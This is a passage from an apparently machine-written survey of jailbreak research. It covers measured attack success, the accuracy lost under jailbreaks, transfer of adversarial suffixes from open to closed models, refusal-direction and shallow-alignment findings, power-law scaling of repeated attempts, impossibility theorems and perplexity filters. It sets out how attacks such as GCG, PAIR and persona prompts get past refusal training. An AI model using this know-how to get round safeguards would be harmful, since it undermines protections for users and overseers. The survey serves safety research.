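Suppose an attacker writes 25 prompts and five of them work. A perfect judge ranks a working prompt first, while a judge that picks at random does so one time in five. With ASR@25, a separate judge scores the replies to all 25 prompts afterwards, so the attack succeeds however the first judge ranked them. The result implies that the first judge's comments did little to help the attacker write better prompts, which is surprising for a method designed around feedback. The target's replies may still have helped, because the attacker continued to receive them.

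The judge that scores the final replies can still affect the results, because the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of replies. At the 4% rate that Boreiko and colleagues measured for the HarmBench judge, 25 harmless replies would produce at least one false success about 64% of the time, if errors were independent and equally common across replies. Panfilov and colleagues used this judge and never saw success above 20% at the most negative gaps, so false alarms must be much rarer on outright refusals. False alarms could still inflate the results for targets that engage with a request but answer harmlessly.

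### The loss of quality after a jailbreak

Even a perfect judge of harmfulness may not know whether an answer is correct. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama models to refuse questions on mathematics or biology, then used eight jailbreaks to get answers and checked whether these were right. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that the model loses:

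tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy.

The second accuracy counts only questions that the model answered, so refusals do not affect it. Llama-3.1-70B originally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. Under PAIR, it lost up to 91% of that accuracy, which would leave about 8%. An attack that fills the prompt with example dialogues reduced accuracy only slightly, which shows that refusal training had not itself removed the model's ability to solve the problems.

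Some of the drop in accuracy under PAIR probably comes from changes to the question. Changing one number in a mathematics problem changes the answer, whereas a loosely reworded request for advice may still get the attacker what they want. Nikolić and colleagues also tested a version of PAIR that instructed the attacker to change only the text around the question. In a separate test, they reworded mathematics problems to sound harmful, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safeguards would make it refuse them. PAIR and TAP got answers more than 99% of the time, and the largest drop in accuracy for any attack was 26%.

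An attack's success rate did not predict its tax. GCG and TAP, for example, got answers to the school problems about equally often but had very different taxes. An attack with a lower success rate can therefore yield more correct answers. Suppose one attack gets answers to 90% of questions with a 60% tax, and another gets answers to 45% with a 10% tax. If the model would normally answer every question correctly, the first attack yields correct answers to 36% of questions and the second to 40.5%.

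Souly and colleagues had found a similar loss by applying jailbreaks to a model without safety training, so refusals could not affect the results. The jailbreaks that made other models most willing to answer tended to make this model's answers worse.

More recent models seem to lose less accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a study from Anthropic, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of mostly biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting. Accuracy generally fell more on questions that needed more reasoning. Nikolić and colleagues had not found smaller losses in larger Llama models when they compared versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

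The two studies used different attacks, which may explain part of the disagreement. Of the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested, 19 encode the request in a cipher, and more capable models are better at decoding ciphers. They also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result. None of their jailbreaks needed a language model to write it, so the study does not show whether PAIR's jailbreak tax has fallen too. GCG suffixes had almost no jailbreak tax on any of the Claude models, probably because they leave the question unchanged.

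### What the results support at each level of access

For attackers who have the model's weights, the evidence is strongest for search. It found more failures than PAIR in small open models, even when the text had to meet a naturalness limit, and suffixes generally preserve the quality of the answer. PRS, which does not use gradients, succeeded more than three times as often as GCG, which does, so gradients were not the main reason search did better.

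Access to token probabilities is enough to run a search like PRS. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* reports 100% success on GPT-4 Turbo for a search that used them. On GPT-4.1 mini, the same search reached 56%, while one that used only text replies reached 98%. The Claude models in the study did not provide probabilities.

With text-only access, the evidence is more limited but leans towards model-written attacks. PAIR and PAP scored highest on GPT-4o in the StrongREJECT comparison. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) reports that PAIR broke GPT-4.1 in fewer rounds than a suffix search did, though each round of PAIR made more parallel calls. Search can also work here. The text-only search succeeded within 200 queries on 100% of requests against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 40% against Claude Sonnet 4.

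When attacker queries or tokens are limited, writing many prompts independently may work better than refining prompts based on the target's replies. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) compares the two approaches with equal numbers of attacker queries or tokens. Independent prompts did better with most attacker models, though they never succeeded against GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting. None of these studies tested both a perturbation search and a strong current attacker model against the same closed frontier model, with equal queries and a judge checked by people, so it is unknown which kind of attack is stronger against such models.

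## Transfer experiments: whether an attack on one model works on another

An attacker without a closed model's weights could spend weeks searching for an attack on an open model, where no provider would see the failed attempts, then send only the finished attack to the closed model. If such attacks transferred reliably, every open model with similar weaknesses would make closed models less safe, and monitoring accounts for repeated attempts would be much less useful.

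"Transfer" can refer to an exact text, a technique or a trained attacker model, and each can transfer without the others. An exact text transfers if the same string works unchanged on another model. A technique transfers if an attacker can use the same approach to write a new text that works on the other model. A trained attacker model transfers if it was trained to attack one model and also writes successful attacks on another. Developers can block an exact text once they have seen it, but FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, has remarked that techniques keep working for longer than exact prompts. Most controlled experiments, however, test exact texts.

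### The dispute over suffixes

Zou and colleagues built two suffixes on Vicuna models and a third on Vicuna and Guanaco, another family of open chat models. They added the suffixes to 388 new requests, which they sent to closed models. In the last row of the table, a request counts as a success if any of the three suffixes worked, or if a fourth made by joining them together did.

| Text sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
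|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The paper's text reports success rates of 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, somewhat higher than the figures in its table. None of the three short suffixes succeeded on as many as half the requests for any of these models. The attack also had more chances to succeed on PaLM 2, because the researchers drew eight replies to each prompt and counted the best. On Claude 2, the four suffixes together worked on about eight of the 388 requests.

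The suffix's success on other models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, even though the loss on the open models used to build it had not gone back up. The search had probably begun to fit the suffix to quirks of those open models.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, built new suffixes on the same combinations of models and tried them on 13 open models. They subtracted the success rate of the plain requests:

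gain = max(0, success rate with the suffix − success rate without it).

The average gain was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and one version of Starling-7B, even though the researchers tested the suffixes on the same 25 requests they had used to build them. Suffixes did not transfer in either direction between the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Even a direct search on the larger version gave an average gain of only four percentage points, or one request in 25.

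The models that resisted the attacks had all been trained on comparisons between alternative replies. Models trained to refuse using only sample answers were much easier to break. In one test, Meade and colleagues trained a base version of Llama 2 on the chat version's replies. The resulting model gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of plain requests on average, but it lacked the chat version's robustness, and a suffix search broke it within a few steps.

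Despite their titles, the two papers agree that some suffixes transfer. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, though they saw little transfer to GPT-4. They call the method unreliable because most searches fail to find a good suffix, and inconsistent because a suffix fails on most other models. These are fair objections to the word "universal", but they matter less to an attacker who can run many searches and needs only one suffix that works. That attacker would still have to query the target to find out which suffix works.

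The two studies also judged success differently, which widens the gap between their results. Meade and colleagues used Llama Guard, which misses many jailbreaks, so the gains they measured may be too low. They report that Zou and colleagues checked responses for refusal phrases, which tends to inflate success rates.

### Which suffixes carry over

With only three suffixes per combination, it is hard to tell whether a method transfers poorly or those particular suffixes happened to. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) built 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests, on both Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B. For some requests, many different suffixes worked, and some suffixes worked on many requests. A suffix could even fail on the request it was built for and succeed on others.

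Ball and colleagues looked for what the successful suffixes had in common inside the model. They computed a "refusal direction" by subtracting the model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones. Three quantities predicted transfer: how far the activations for the request without a suffix pointed in this direction, how far the suffix moved the activations in the opposite direction, and how far it moved them perpendicular to the refusal direction.

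In a two-dimensional toy example, the refusal direction is (1, 0). If a plain request produces activations of (3, 1) and adding a suffix changes them to (1, 2), the push away from refusal is 3 − 1 = 2 and the sideways shift is 2 − 1 = 1. A request that started at (1.5, 1) would need a smaller push. By contrast, similarity in meaning between two requests only weakly predicted whether a suffix for one would work on the other.

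Suffixes from Llama 3.2, the more resistant model, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found a similar pattern with a different kind of attack, which uses evolutionary search to develop simulated conversations. Attacks built on stronger open models often worked on smaller ones, while the largest open model resisted attacks from the others. This pattern helps protect closed models, since an attacker who starts from a small open model has to transfer the attack in the harder direction.

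### Similar models and shared weaknesses

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested whether attacks carry over between models that represent text in similar ways. They used 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Their paper was first titled *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* and later *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*.

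To compare two models, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded each model's activations at the last token, about 80% of the way through its layers. For every prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts with the closest activations in each model. The similarity score is

similarity = neighbour links found in both models / neighbour links found in either model.

If the three nearest neighbours of a prompt are B, C and D in one model and B, C and E in the other, the models share two of the four distinct neighbours, so the similarity is 0.5. The two models' activations can differ in size, and refusals should not affect the measure because the prompts are harmless.

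The researchers then applied 33 jailbreaks to 313 harmful requests, for a total of 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten replies to each prompt from every model. They measured an attack's strength as the average StrongREJECT score of the ten replies, and counted the attack as successful if the highest-scoring reply scored at least 0.5.

For each pair of models, they calculated how well an attack's strength on one model, the source, predicted whether it would succeed on the other, the target. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen attack that failed. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

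Pairs of very similar models never had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one, so similarity seems to be sufficient but not necessary for an attack's strength to carry over. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but that comparison included only six models, three of which are versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters.

AUROC also doesn't measure how often attacks succeed, so the result is better evidence of which attacks will transfer than of how many will. If only ten of the 10,329 prompts worked on a target, and they were the ten strongest on the source, AUROC would be 1 even though the target resisted 99.9% of the attacks.

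### Making one model more like another

Similar models might share weaknesses for some other reason, such as similar safety training. Angell and colleagues tested this by making two models more similar. They trained a student model to imitate a teacher from a different family, using the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They never sent the teacher a harmful request, and they added refusals the student had generated to the training data to preserve its ability to refuse.

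In the largest of three such experiments, training raised the similarity between Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-27B from 0.28 to 0.42. The two models agreed on about 44 of every 100 neighbours before training and about 59 after. Attacks that were strong on the student then worked better on the teacher, in all three experiments and at every threshold for "strong". The same was true of suffixes built specially on the student.

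This is much better evidence than the correlation, but the researchers measured transfer only for attacks that were strong on the student, and training changes which attacks those are. If the added refusals made the student harder to jailbreak, the attacks that still worked would be more powerful and might do better on any target. Training the student to imitate an unrelated model would test this.

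The imitation effect may help explain the 2023 results. Vicuna was trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT, so it already imitated one of the models that its suffixes worked on. But Meade and colleagues tried suffixes from 21 sources, including a model that imitated Llama 2, and even the best source's suffixes hardly worked on Llama 2 itself. Similarity between models probably isn't enough for an attack to transfer when the target resists nearly every attack of that kind.

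Attacks transfer more easily between models that share a base. *One Leak Away* (2025) studied models that developers had fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B-Chat. A simple classifier that used only the base model's activations predicted whether a jailbreak would work on a fine-tuned version left out of its training data, with an accuracy of around 75% or more. Attackers can therefore use a public model to test jailbreaks meant for a private product built on it.

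### Readable text, techniques and trained attackers

If transfer depends on how models represent text, attacks in ordinary language should transfer better than attacks that rely on the quirks of one model. Consistent with this, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* reports in its final abstract that persona-style jailbreaks transferred far more often than cipher-based ones. Some of the difference could arise because a cipher attack works only if the target model can decode the cipher.

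*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) tested attacks that alter a language model's internal representations directly instead of its text input. These attacks jailbroke the models they were built on but failed on others. The later abstract, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, extends the argument to images, which each model converts into its own internal format. Text gives every model the same input, but suffixes still transfer unevenly, so a shared input is not enough to make an attack transfer.

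In *SoK*'s comparison of several methods, the attack with the best average transfer rate, about 43%, relies on models' tendency to continue from an agreeing opening. PAP's persuasive rewordings also transferred well. Attacks that use readable text therefore transferred well, but not clearly better than all the others.

Transfer is harder to test for a technique than for a fixed text, because a technique produces different text for each target. The attacking models in the experiments by Hagendorff and colleagues needed no new instructions for each target, yet their success varied as widely as that of suffixes, from most requests on DeepSeek-V3 to almost none on Claude 4 Sonnet. Unlike a fixed text, however, a conversational attacker can respond to a refusal. Similarly, one of the researchers in the study by Zou and colleagues reworded the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5, spending at most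 30 seconds on each, and nearly all of them then succeeded.

There is less evidence on transfer for trained attackers than for other kinds. Panfilov and colleagues mention that trained attackers have done poorly against newer targets. This may be because they learn the particular weaknesses of the model they trained against. GPT-Red, an attacker model that transferred from a simulation to a live agent, is a more encouraging case for red teams.

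### Measurements from 2026

*JailBound* (2026) built attacks on Qwen2.5-14B and sent them unchanged to other models. They succeeded 41.2% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B and less often on three closed models from 2025: 36.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 29.5% on GPT-4.1 and 20.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. *ContextualJailbreak* sent 40 attacks from one open model to several closed ones. On two Claude models, the average success rate was 16.2% by one measure and 6.2% by a stricter one, or about 13 and 5 of the 80 attempts.

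Attack texts built on small open models can therefore still work unchanged on much larger closed ones, but at rates well below the headline rates reported for GPT-3.5 in 2023. Even a 6% success rate is useful to an attacker who can prepare hundreds of texts in private, if the successes are on requests the attacker cares about.

A stronger claim comes from CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a podcast episode of 24 September 2026. According to its summary, the guest, Matt Fredrikson, described jailbreaks from small open models that "transferred straight to frontier systems". Fredrikson runs the red-teaming company Gray Swan AI and was one of Zou's co-authors in 2023. The summary doesn't include model names, dates or success rates, so the remark may well refer to the 2023 work and is weak evidence about current systems.

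In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI says that token-search attacks still work, but that they transfer less well from open models as companies' training methods have diverged. This fits the finding that dissimilar models share fewer weaknesses. It is harder to reconcile with a hypothesis, cited by Angell and colleagues, that models trained in different ways are converging on the same representations. Both could be true if models increasingly represent the meaning of text in similar ways while their safety training diverges, but nobody has measured this for closed models.

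### Weak targets and published attacks

Almost any attack will seem to transfer to a target with weak safeguards. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), which proposes using small models to screen prompts for larger ones, illustrates transfer with a prompt that worked on both Llama-3-70B and OPT-125m. But OPT-125m is tiny and has no refusal training, so it might have answered the same request without the jailbreak.

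Transfer results on strong models also need to be compared with the success rate when no attack is used. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested attack images built on a model with 7 billion parameters. On GPT-5, the requests succeeded 24% of the time with no attack and 26% with the best attack. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate fell from 30% with no attack to 20% with the researchers' own method. The formula used by Meade and colleagues would record that ten-point drop as a gain of zero, so it hides cases where an attack makes the target less likely to comply. It can also turn random variation around zero into a small positive average.

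To measure how much of an attack's effectiveness carries over to another model, researchers need to subtract the baseline and also know how often the attack succeeds when they build it directly on that model. For example, an attack might succeed 40% of the time when transferred to one model and 20% when transferred to another, while direct attacks succeed 80% and 25% of the time. The transferred attack achieves half the direct success rate on the first model and four-fifths on the second, so it transfers better to the second despite succeeding less often there. This comparison needs a direct gradient search, which researchers can't run on closed models.

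The transfer rate also depends on which attacks a study tries on the target. Some studies try every attack, and others try only those that worked on the source. If 50 of 100 attacks work on the source and 20 of those 50 also work on the target, the transfer rate is 40% when only the 50 are tried. It is 20% when all 100 are tried, assuming none of the other 50 work on the target.

A published attack may stop working because the developer has seen it. Meade and colleagues gave little weight to their results on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for this reason, and because they did not know what filters or hidden instructions the developer had added. Building new suffixes, as they did, gets past a block on a particular string but does not help if the developer has trained the model to resist similar strings.

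## Theory and internal measurements: why safeguards fail

Researchers have looked for weaknesses in refusal training that would explain why both suffixes and attacks in ordinary prose succeed.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two explanations for why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and these goals can conflict. An attack can create a situation in which a refusal would be an unlikely continuation of the text or would break a harmless-looking instruction. The second is mismatched generalisation, in which safety training doesn't cover all of the model's abilities. A model learns from far more varied text before safety training than during it, so it may understand a request in a form that it never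 learned to refuse.

Both explanations can apply to either kind of attack. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) exploits competing objectives by making the model likely to begin its reply with agreement, after which it rarely refuses. GCG's suffixes also look unlike anything in normal safety data, which suggests mismatched generalisation. The garbled requests of Best-of-N fit mismatched generalisation better than competing objectives. A persuasive prompt written by an attacker model mainly sets helpfulness against safety, though a long conversation may also go beyond what safety training covered.

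Wei and colleagues tested their ideas on 32 requests based on the developers' red teaming. An attack that dictated a cooperative opening got GPT-4 to give harmful answers to seven of them, while the same attack with a neutral greeting got two. An attack that imposed rules on the reply's wording got eight, but it got none when the researchers reversed the rules. These controls suggest that the conflict between goals mattered, not just the extra text.

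The evidence for mismatched generalisation comes partly from comparing models. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not read requests in a standard text encoding, and gave harmful answers to 3% of them. GPT-4 could read them, but its safety training did not cover this ability, and it gave harmful answers to 34%. Wei and colleagues therefore argue that making models larger will not solve the problem, and that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

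They could confirm this only indirectly, because the models were closed and nobody outside the companies knew what the safety data contained. The two categories, conflicting goals and mismatched generalisation, are also broad enough to fit almost any attack after it has worked. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation by combining attacks that a model resists individually. However, combining attacks may also intensify the conflict between goals, so success would not clearly favour one explanation.

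### Safety training a few tokens deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue more specifically that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. On 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with one of two stock refusal phrases. When the researchers made the base version of the model, which had no safety training, start its replies with a refusal phrase, the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. A developer could therefore make a model look safe by changing little besides its opening words.

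To see whether training had done this, Qi and colleagues compared the chat and base models at each position in a set of harmful answers. If the chat model gives the possible next tokens probabilities p and the base model gives them probabilities q, the difference between the two is

D = Σ p × log(p / q).

Suppose the chat model gives a refusal word a probability of 0.9 and everything else 0.1, while the base model does the reverse. D is then about 1.76. If both models give the same probabilities, D is zero. In the experiment, D was much higher over the first few tokens than later, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model behaved much like the base model. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content 42.1% of the time.

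Qi and colleagues blame the training data. People who write sample answers do not start a harmful answer and then refuse, and a model that nearly always opens with a refusal is rarely penalized for what would come later. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens receive stronger training signals because they influence everything after them. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves that, if the model tends to continue in line with what it has already written, common training methods leave later tokens almost unchanged.

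As a test, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model on 256 examples in which a reply begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. To preserve the model's usefulness, they also included ordinary requests.

| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First five tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| GCG, same 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
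| GCG, another test set | 65.6% | 19.0% |

Deeper training made every attack tested less successful, which supports the explanation. But GCG's success rate on the 330 requests fell by only half, which suggests that suffixes do more than get the target past the opening of its reply. The researchers did not test attacks written by a language model. A gradual conversation might exploit the same weakness, because the target's own earlier replies make a refusal look out of place.

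Shallow safety training, whose effect is concentrated in the first few tokens of a response, is common but avoidable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changes the order of the training examples and reports 2.7 times as much suppression of unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as shallow, and trains a model to assess the exchange before it decides, which spreads the effect of training across the assessment.

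### A direction for refusal

The refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, helps predict which suffixes transfer. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) showed in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that it also controls refusal. They found one such direction in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Erasing it from the activations mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

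This is causal evidence, because the researchers changed the activations and observed the effect. It does not show what the direction represents, and Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could represent harm or danger instead of refusal. Removing the direction was also less effective when Llama-2-7B had its default safety instructions. The model then gave harmful answers to 22.6% of requests, compared with 79.9% without those instructions.

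Later work disputes that a single direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports regions of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing for safety and refusing for lack of ability, and finds a distinct direction for each, but pushing a model along any of them has much the same effect. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that the extra directions provide no real backup, since removing just one disabled refusal in the four models they tested.

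Arditi and colleagues also added one adversarial suffix to 128 harmful requests on a small Qwen model and compared its effect on the refusal direction with that of random suffixes of the same length. The random suffixes left the refusal signal high, while the adversarial one lowered it to about the level of harmless requests. Attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between tokens, had shifted their attention from the request to the adversarial suffix.

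That finding came from one suffix on one model, but later studies are consistent with it. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) covers 1,200 suffixes built on Gemma2-2B and finds that the more universal ones divert attention more strongly. In the transfer study by Ball and colleagues, the three most successful suffixes weakened the refusal signal far more than the three least successful.

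### Suffixes and readable attacks in the same models

Coalson and Hong measured six attacks of both kinds, including GCG, PAIR and the persuasive rewordings of PAP. All six weakened the refusal direction in most cases, by up to 83%. When they trained models to spread refusal over several independent directions, the attacks' average success rate fell to 1.6%. These results are the best evidence that suffixes and readable attacks share a mechanism.

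Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, complicate the picture by measuring harmfulness and refusal separately. Following earlier work, they take the harmfulness signal at the last token of the request and the refusal signal at the formatting tokens just after it. On Llama-3.1-8B, successful prompts from three attacks looked quite different before the reply began:

| Attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
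|---|---|---|
| Persona | High | Low |
| PAIR | Low | High |
| Request disguised as code | Low | Low |

The PAIR result is odd because the model complied despite a high refusal signal. This conflicts with Coalson and Hong's result and with Chua and colleagues' own summary, in which successful attacks suppress refusal. The measurements differ, since the table reflects a single late layer and Coalson and Hong averaged across layers. PAIR's low harmfulness signal may also be partly accurate, because an attacker model can reword a request until its text is milder.

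Chua and colleagues left out GCG, which adds an adversarial suffix to the prompt. According to Arditi and colleagues, an earlier study found that suffixes barely change a model's representation of harmfulness. If so, suffixes work more like the persona attack, in which the model represents the request as harmful but does not refuse.

The harmfulness signal also returns while the model is writing. Chua and colleagues found it in the first 32 tokens of replies to persona and PAIR prompts, too late to stop the answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the model's recognition of harm grows as a harmful reply gets longer, but is clear only at the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. This fits the shallow-training account and Yong and Bach's finding that reasoning models can identify a request as harmful and still answer it.

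Jailbreaks probably succeed for reasons beyond a weakened harm signal. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that most effective attacks reduced the model's internal signal of harm, but attacks that reduced it more were not consistently more successful. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes successful attacks that leave safety features active but route the computation around them. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024), the features that predicted success differed between attacks and between models. All these measurements come from open models, most of them small, so the findings may not apply to the strongest closed models.

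### Why repeated tries follow a power law

On any one request, the chance that every independent try fails falls exponentially with the number of tries, but Hughes and colleagues found a much slower power law for Best-of-N. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found that individual requests followed exponentials while the average over requests in the same data followed a power law.

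A toy set of 160 requests shows how this can happen. The last four columns give the expected number of requests that still have no harmful answer.

| Chance per try | Requests | After 10 tries | After 100 | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 27.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1% | 40 | 36.2 | 14.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 19.8 | 18.1 | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 3.7 |
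| 0.001% | 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| All | 160 | 103.9 | 52.6 | 26.3 | 12.7 |

Among requests with the same chance of success per try, the number not yet jailbroken falls exponentially with the number of tries, N. The total across all requests falls more slowly, roughly as N^(−0.3), so it halves with each tenfold increase in tries. Easy requests are jailbroken first, so harder ones make up more of what remains. The total keeps halving because each tenfold drop in the chance of success roughly halves the number of requests at that level.

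Schaeffer and colleagues prove the general version. For large N, −log(ASR@N) is close to the share of requests that still fail after N tries. That share shrinks like N^(−b) if the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), where p is a request's chance of success per try. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. The power law therefore does not require the attacker to learn or the model to weaken over time. The proof assumes independent tries, so it does not cover adaptive attacks such as PAIR.

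The theory also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception. Best-of-N eventually succeeded on every request, and the success rate rose faster than a power law because no group of very hard requests remained. The toy set would behave the same way beyond 10,000 tries. Biroli similarly suggests that the exponential growth others have reported at large N appears because finite test sets run out of hard requests.

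A small test provides little information about requests whose chance of success per try is far below one divided by the number of tries. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore estimate how the chance of success varies across requests instead of extending the average curve. On synthetic data, this reduced the error in the estimated exponent about tenfold.

### What the impossibility results prove

Impossibility results show that a particular safeguard cannot be perfect, but not how much effort an attack would take. An attack with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success takes a thousand tries on average, and one with a one-in-a-billion chance takes a billion, yet either chance is enough to make the safeguard imperfect.

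Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved one P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

Here α is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. Text typical of that component raises its weight, much as evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis. If each sentence supplies at least β units of evidence on average, there is a prompt that brings the model's average behaviour within ε of the bad component's level, with a length in sentences of

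(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4).

Suppose α is about two in a billion, so that log(1/α) is 20, and β is 10. Each sentence multiplies the odds of the bad component by about 22,000, so the two components are about even after two sentences. For ε = 0.1, the formula gives 2.4 sentences, so the prompt needs three. Making bad behaviour much rarer therefore adds little to the length of the prompt.

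The theorem assumes that safety training has not completely removed the bad component, and that this component behaves badly whatever the prompt. The proof builds the prompt from the bad component's own text. An outsider cannot sample that text directly, and a filter might easily recognise it. In an experiment on Llama 2 13B, Wolf and colleagues used a fine-tuned model to stand in for the bad component, and behaviour shifted after roughly the predicted three sentences. But they tested traits such as agreeableness, not harmful requests.

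Two results depend on continuity. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) proves that one model cannot exactly match an ideal for harmful inputs and a different ideal for harmless ones, because two sufficiently smooth functions that agree on a small region agree everywhere connected to it. A model could still approximate both ideals very closely. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) shows that a program that rewrites prompts to stop prompt injection cannot make every output safe if it leaves safe prompts unchanged and gives similar prompts similar rewrites. This result may not apply to a filter that blocks prompts, because blocking is an abrupt change.

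*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters directly. Its main theorem uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. A model with enough computing time can read a harmful instruction inside such a puzzle, but a much faster filter cannot tell the prompt from an innocent one. The theorem assumes that such puzzles exist and that the filter cannot inspect the model's weights. It shows only that there is some model that defeats every filter of this kind, and the researchers concede that the model they construct may be contrived.

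Ball and colleagues also prove a result for output filters that holds even when the filter runs longer than the model. It relies on a definition of harm constructed so that harmful answers are computationally indistinguishable from safe ones. Neither theorem shows how often a filter would fail against the attacks people actually use. The theorem on prompts also does not rule out that a filter as powerful as the model could work, though Ball and colleagues ask how a developer would then ensure that the filter itself was safe.

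## Trials of filters, classifiers and added instructions

Theory doesn't show how often a safeguard would stop real attacks, so researchers also test safeguards directly. The first safeguards they put around chat models targeted the suffixes generated by Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which look nothing like ordinary text.

### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter blocks prompts whose perplexity, a measure of how improbable the tokens are on average, is too high. The filter uses a language model to calculate each token's probability from all the tokens before it, whereas the comparison by Boreiko and colleagues used a table of neighbouring token pairs.

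Some filters score short windows of text separately, because an unlikely token raises the perplexity of a short text more than that of a long one. For example, if every token in a prompt has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. Lowering one token's probability to 1 in 100,000 raises the perplexity to 100 if the prompt has four tokens, but to only about 13 if it has 40.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested the whole-prompt and windowed filters against GCG on five open models. They set the threshold just high enough to let through every plain request in their test set. At most 1% of the prompts with suffixes passed. However, the whole-prompt filter flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter about 9%. Jain and colleagues considered this too many to block, and suggested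 sending flagged prompts to other defences instead.

Jain and colleagues also tested suffixes optimised to pass the filter. These nearly always got past the whole-prompt version, but only about 20% got past the windowed one, and the jailbreaks became less effective. They concluded that the search methods of 2023 struggled to find suffixes that both passed the filter and jailbroke the model.

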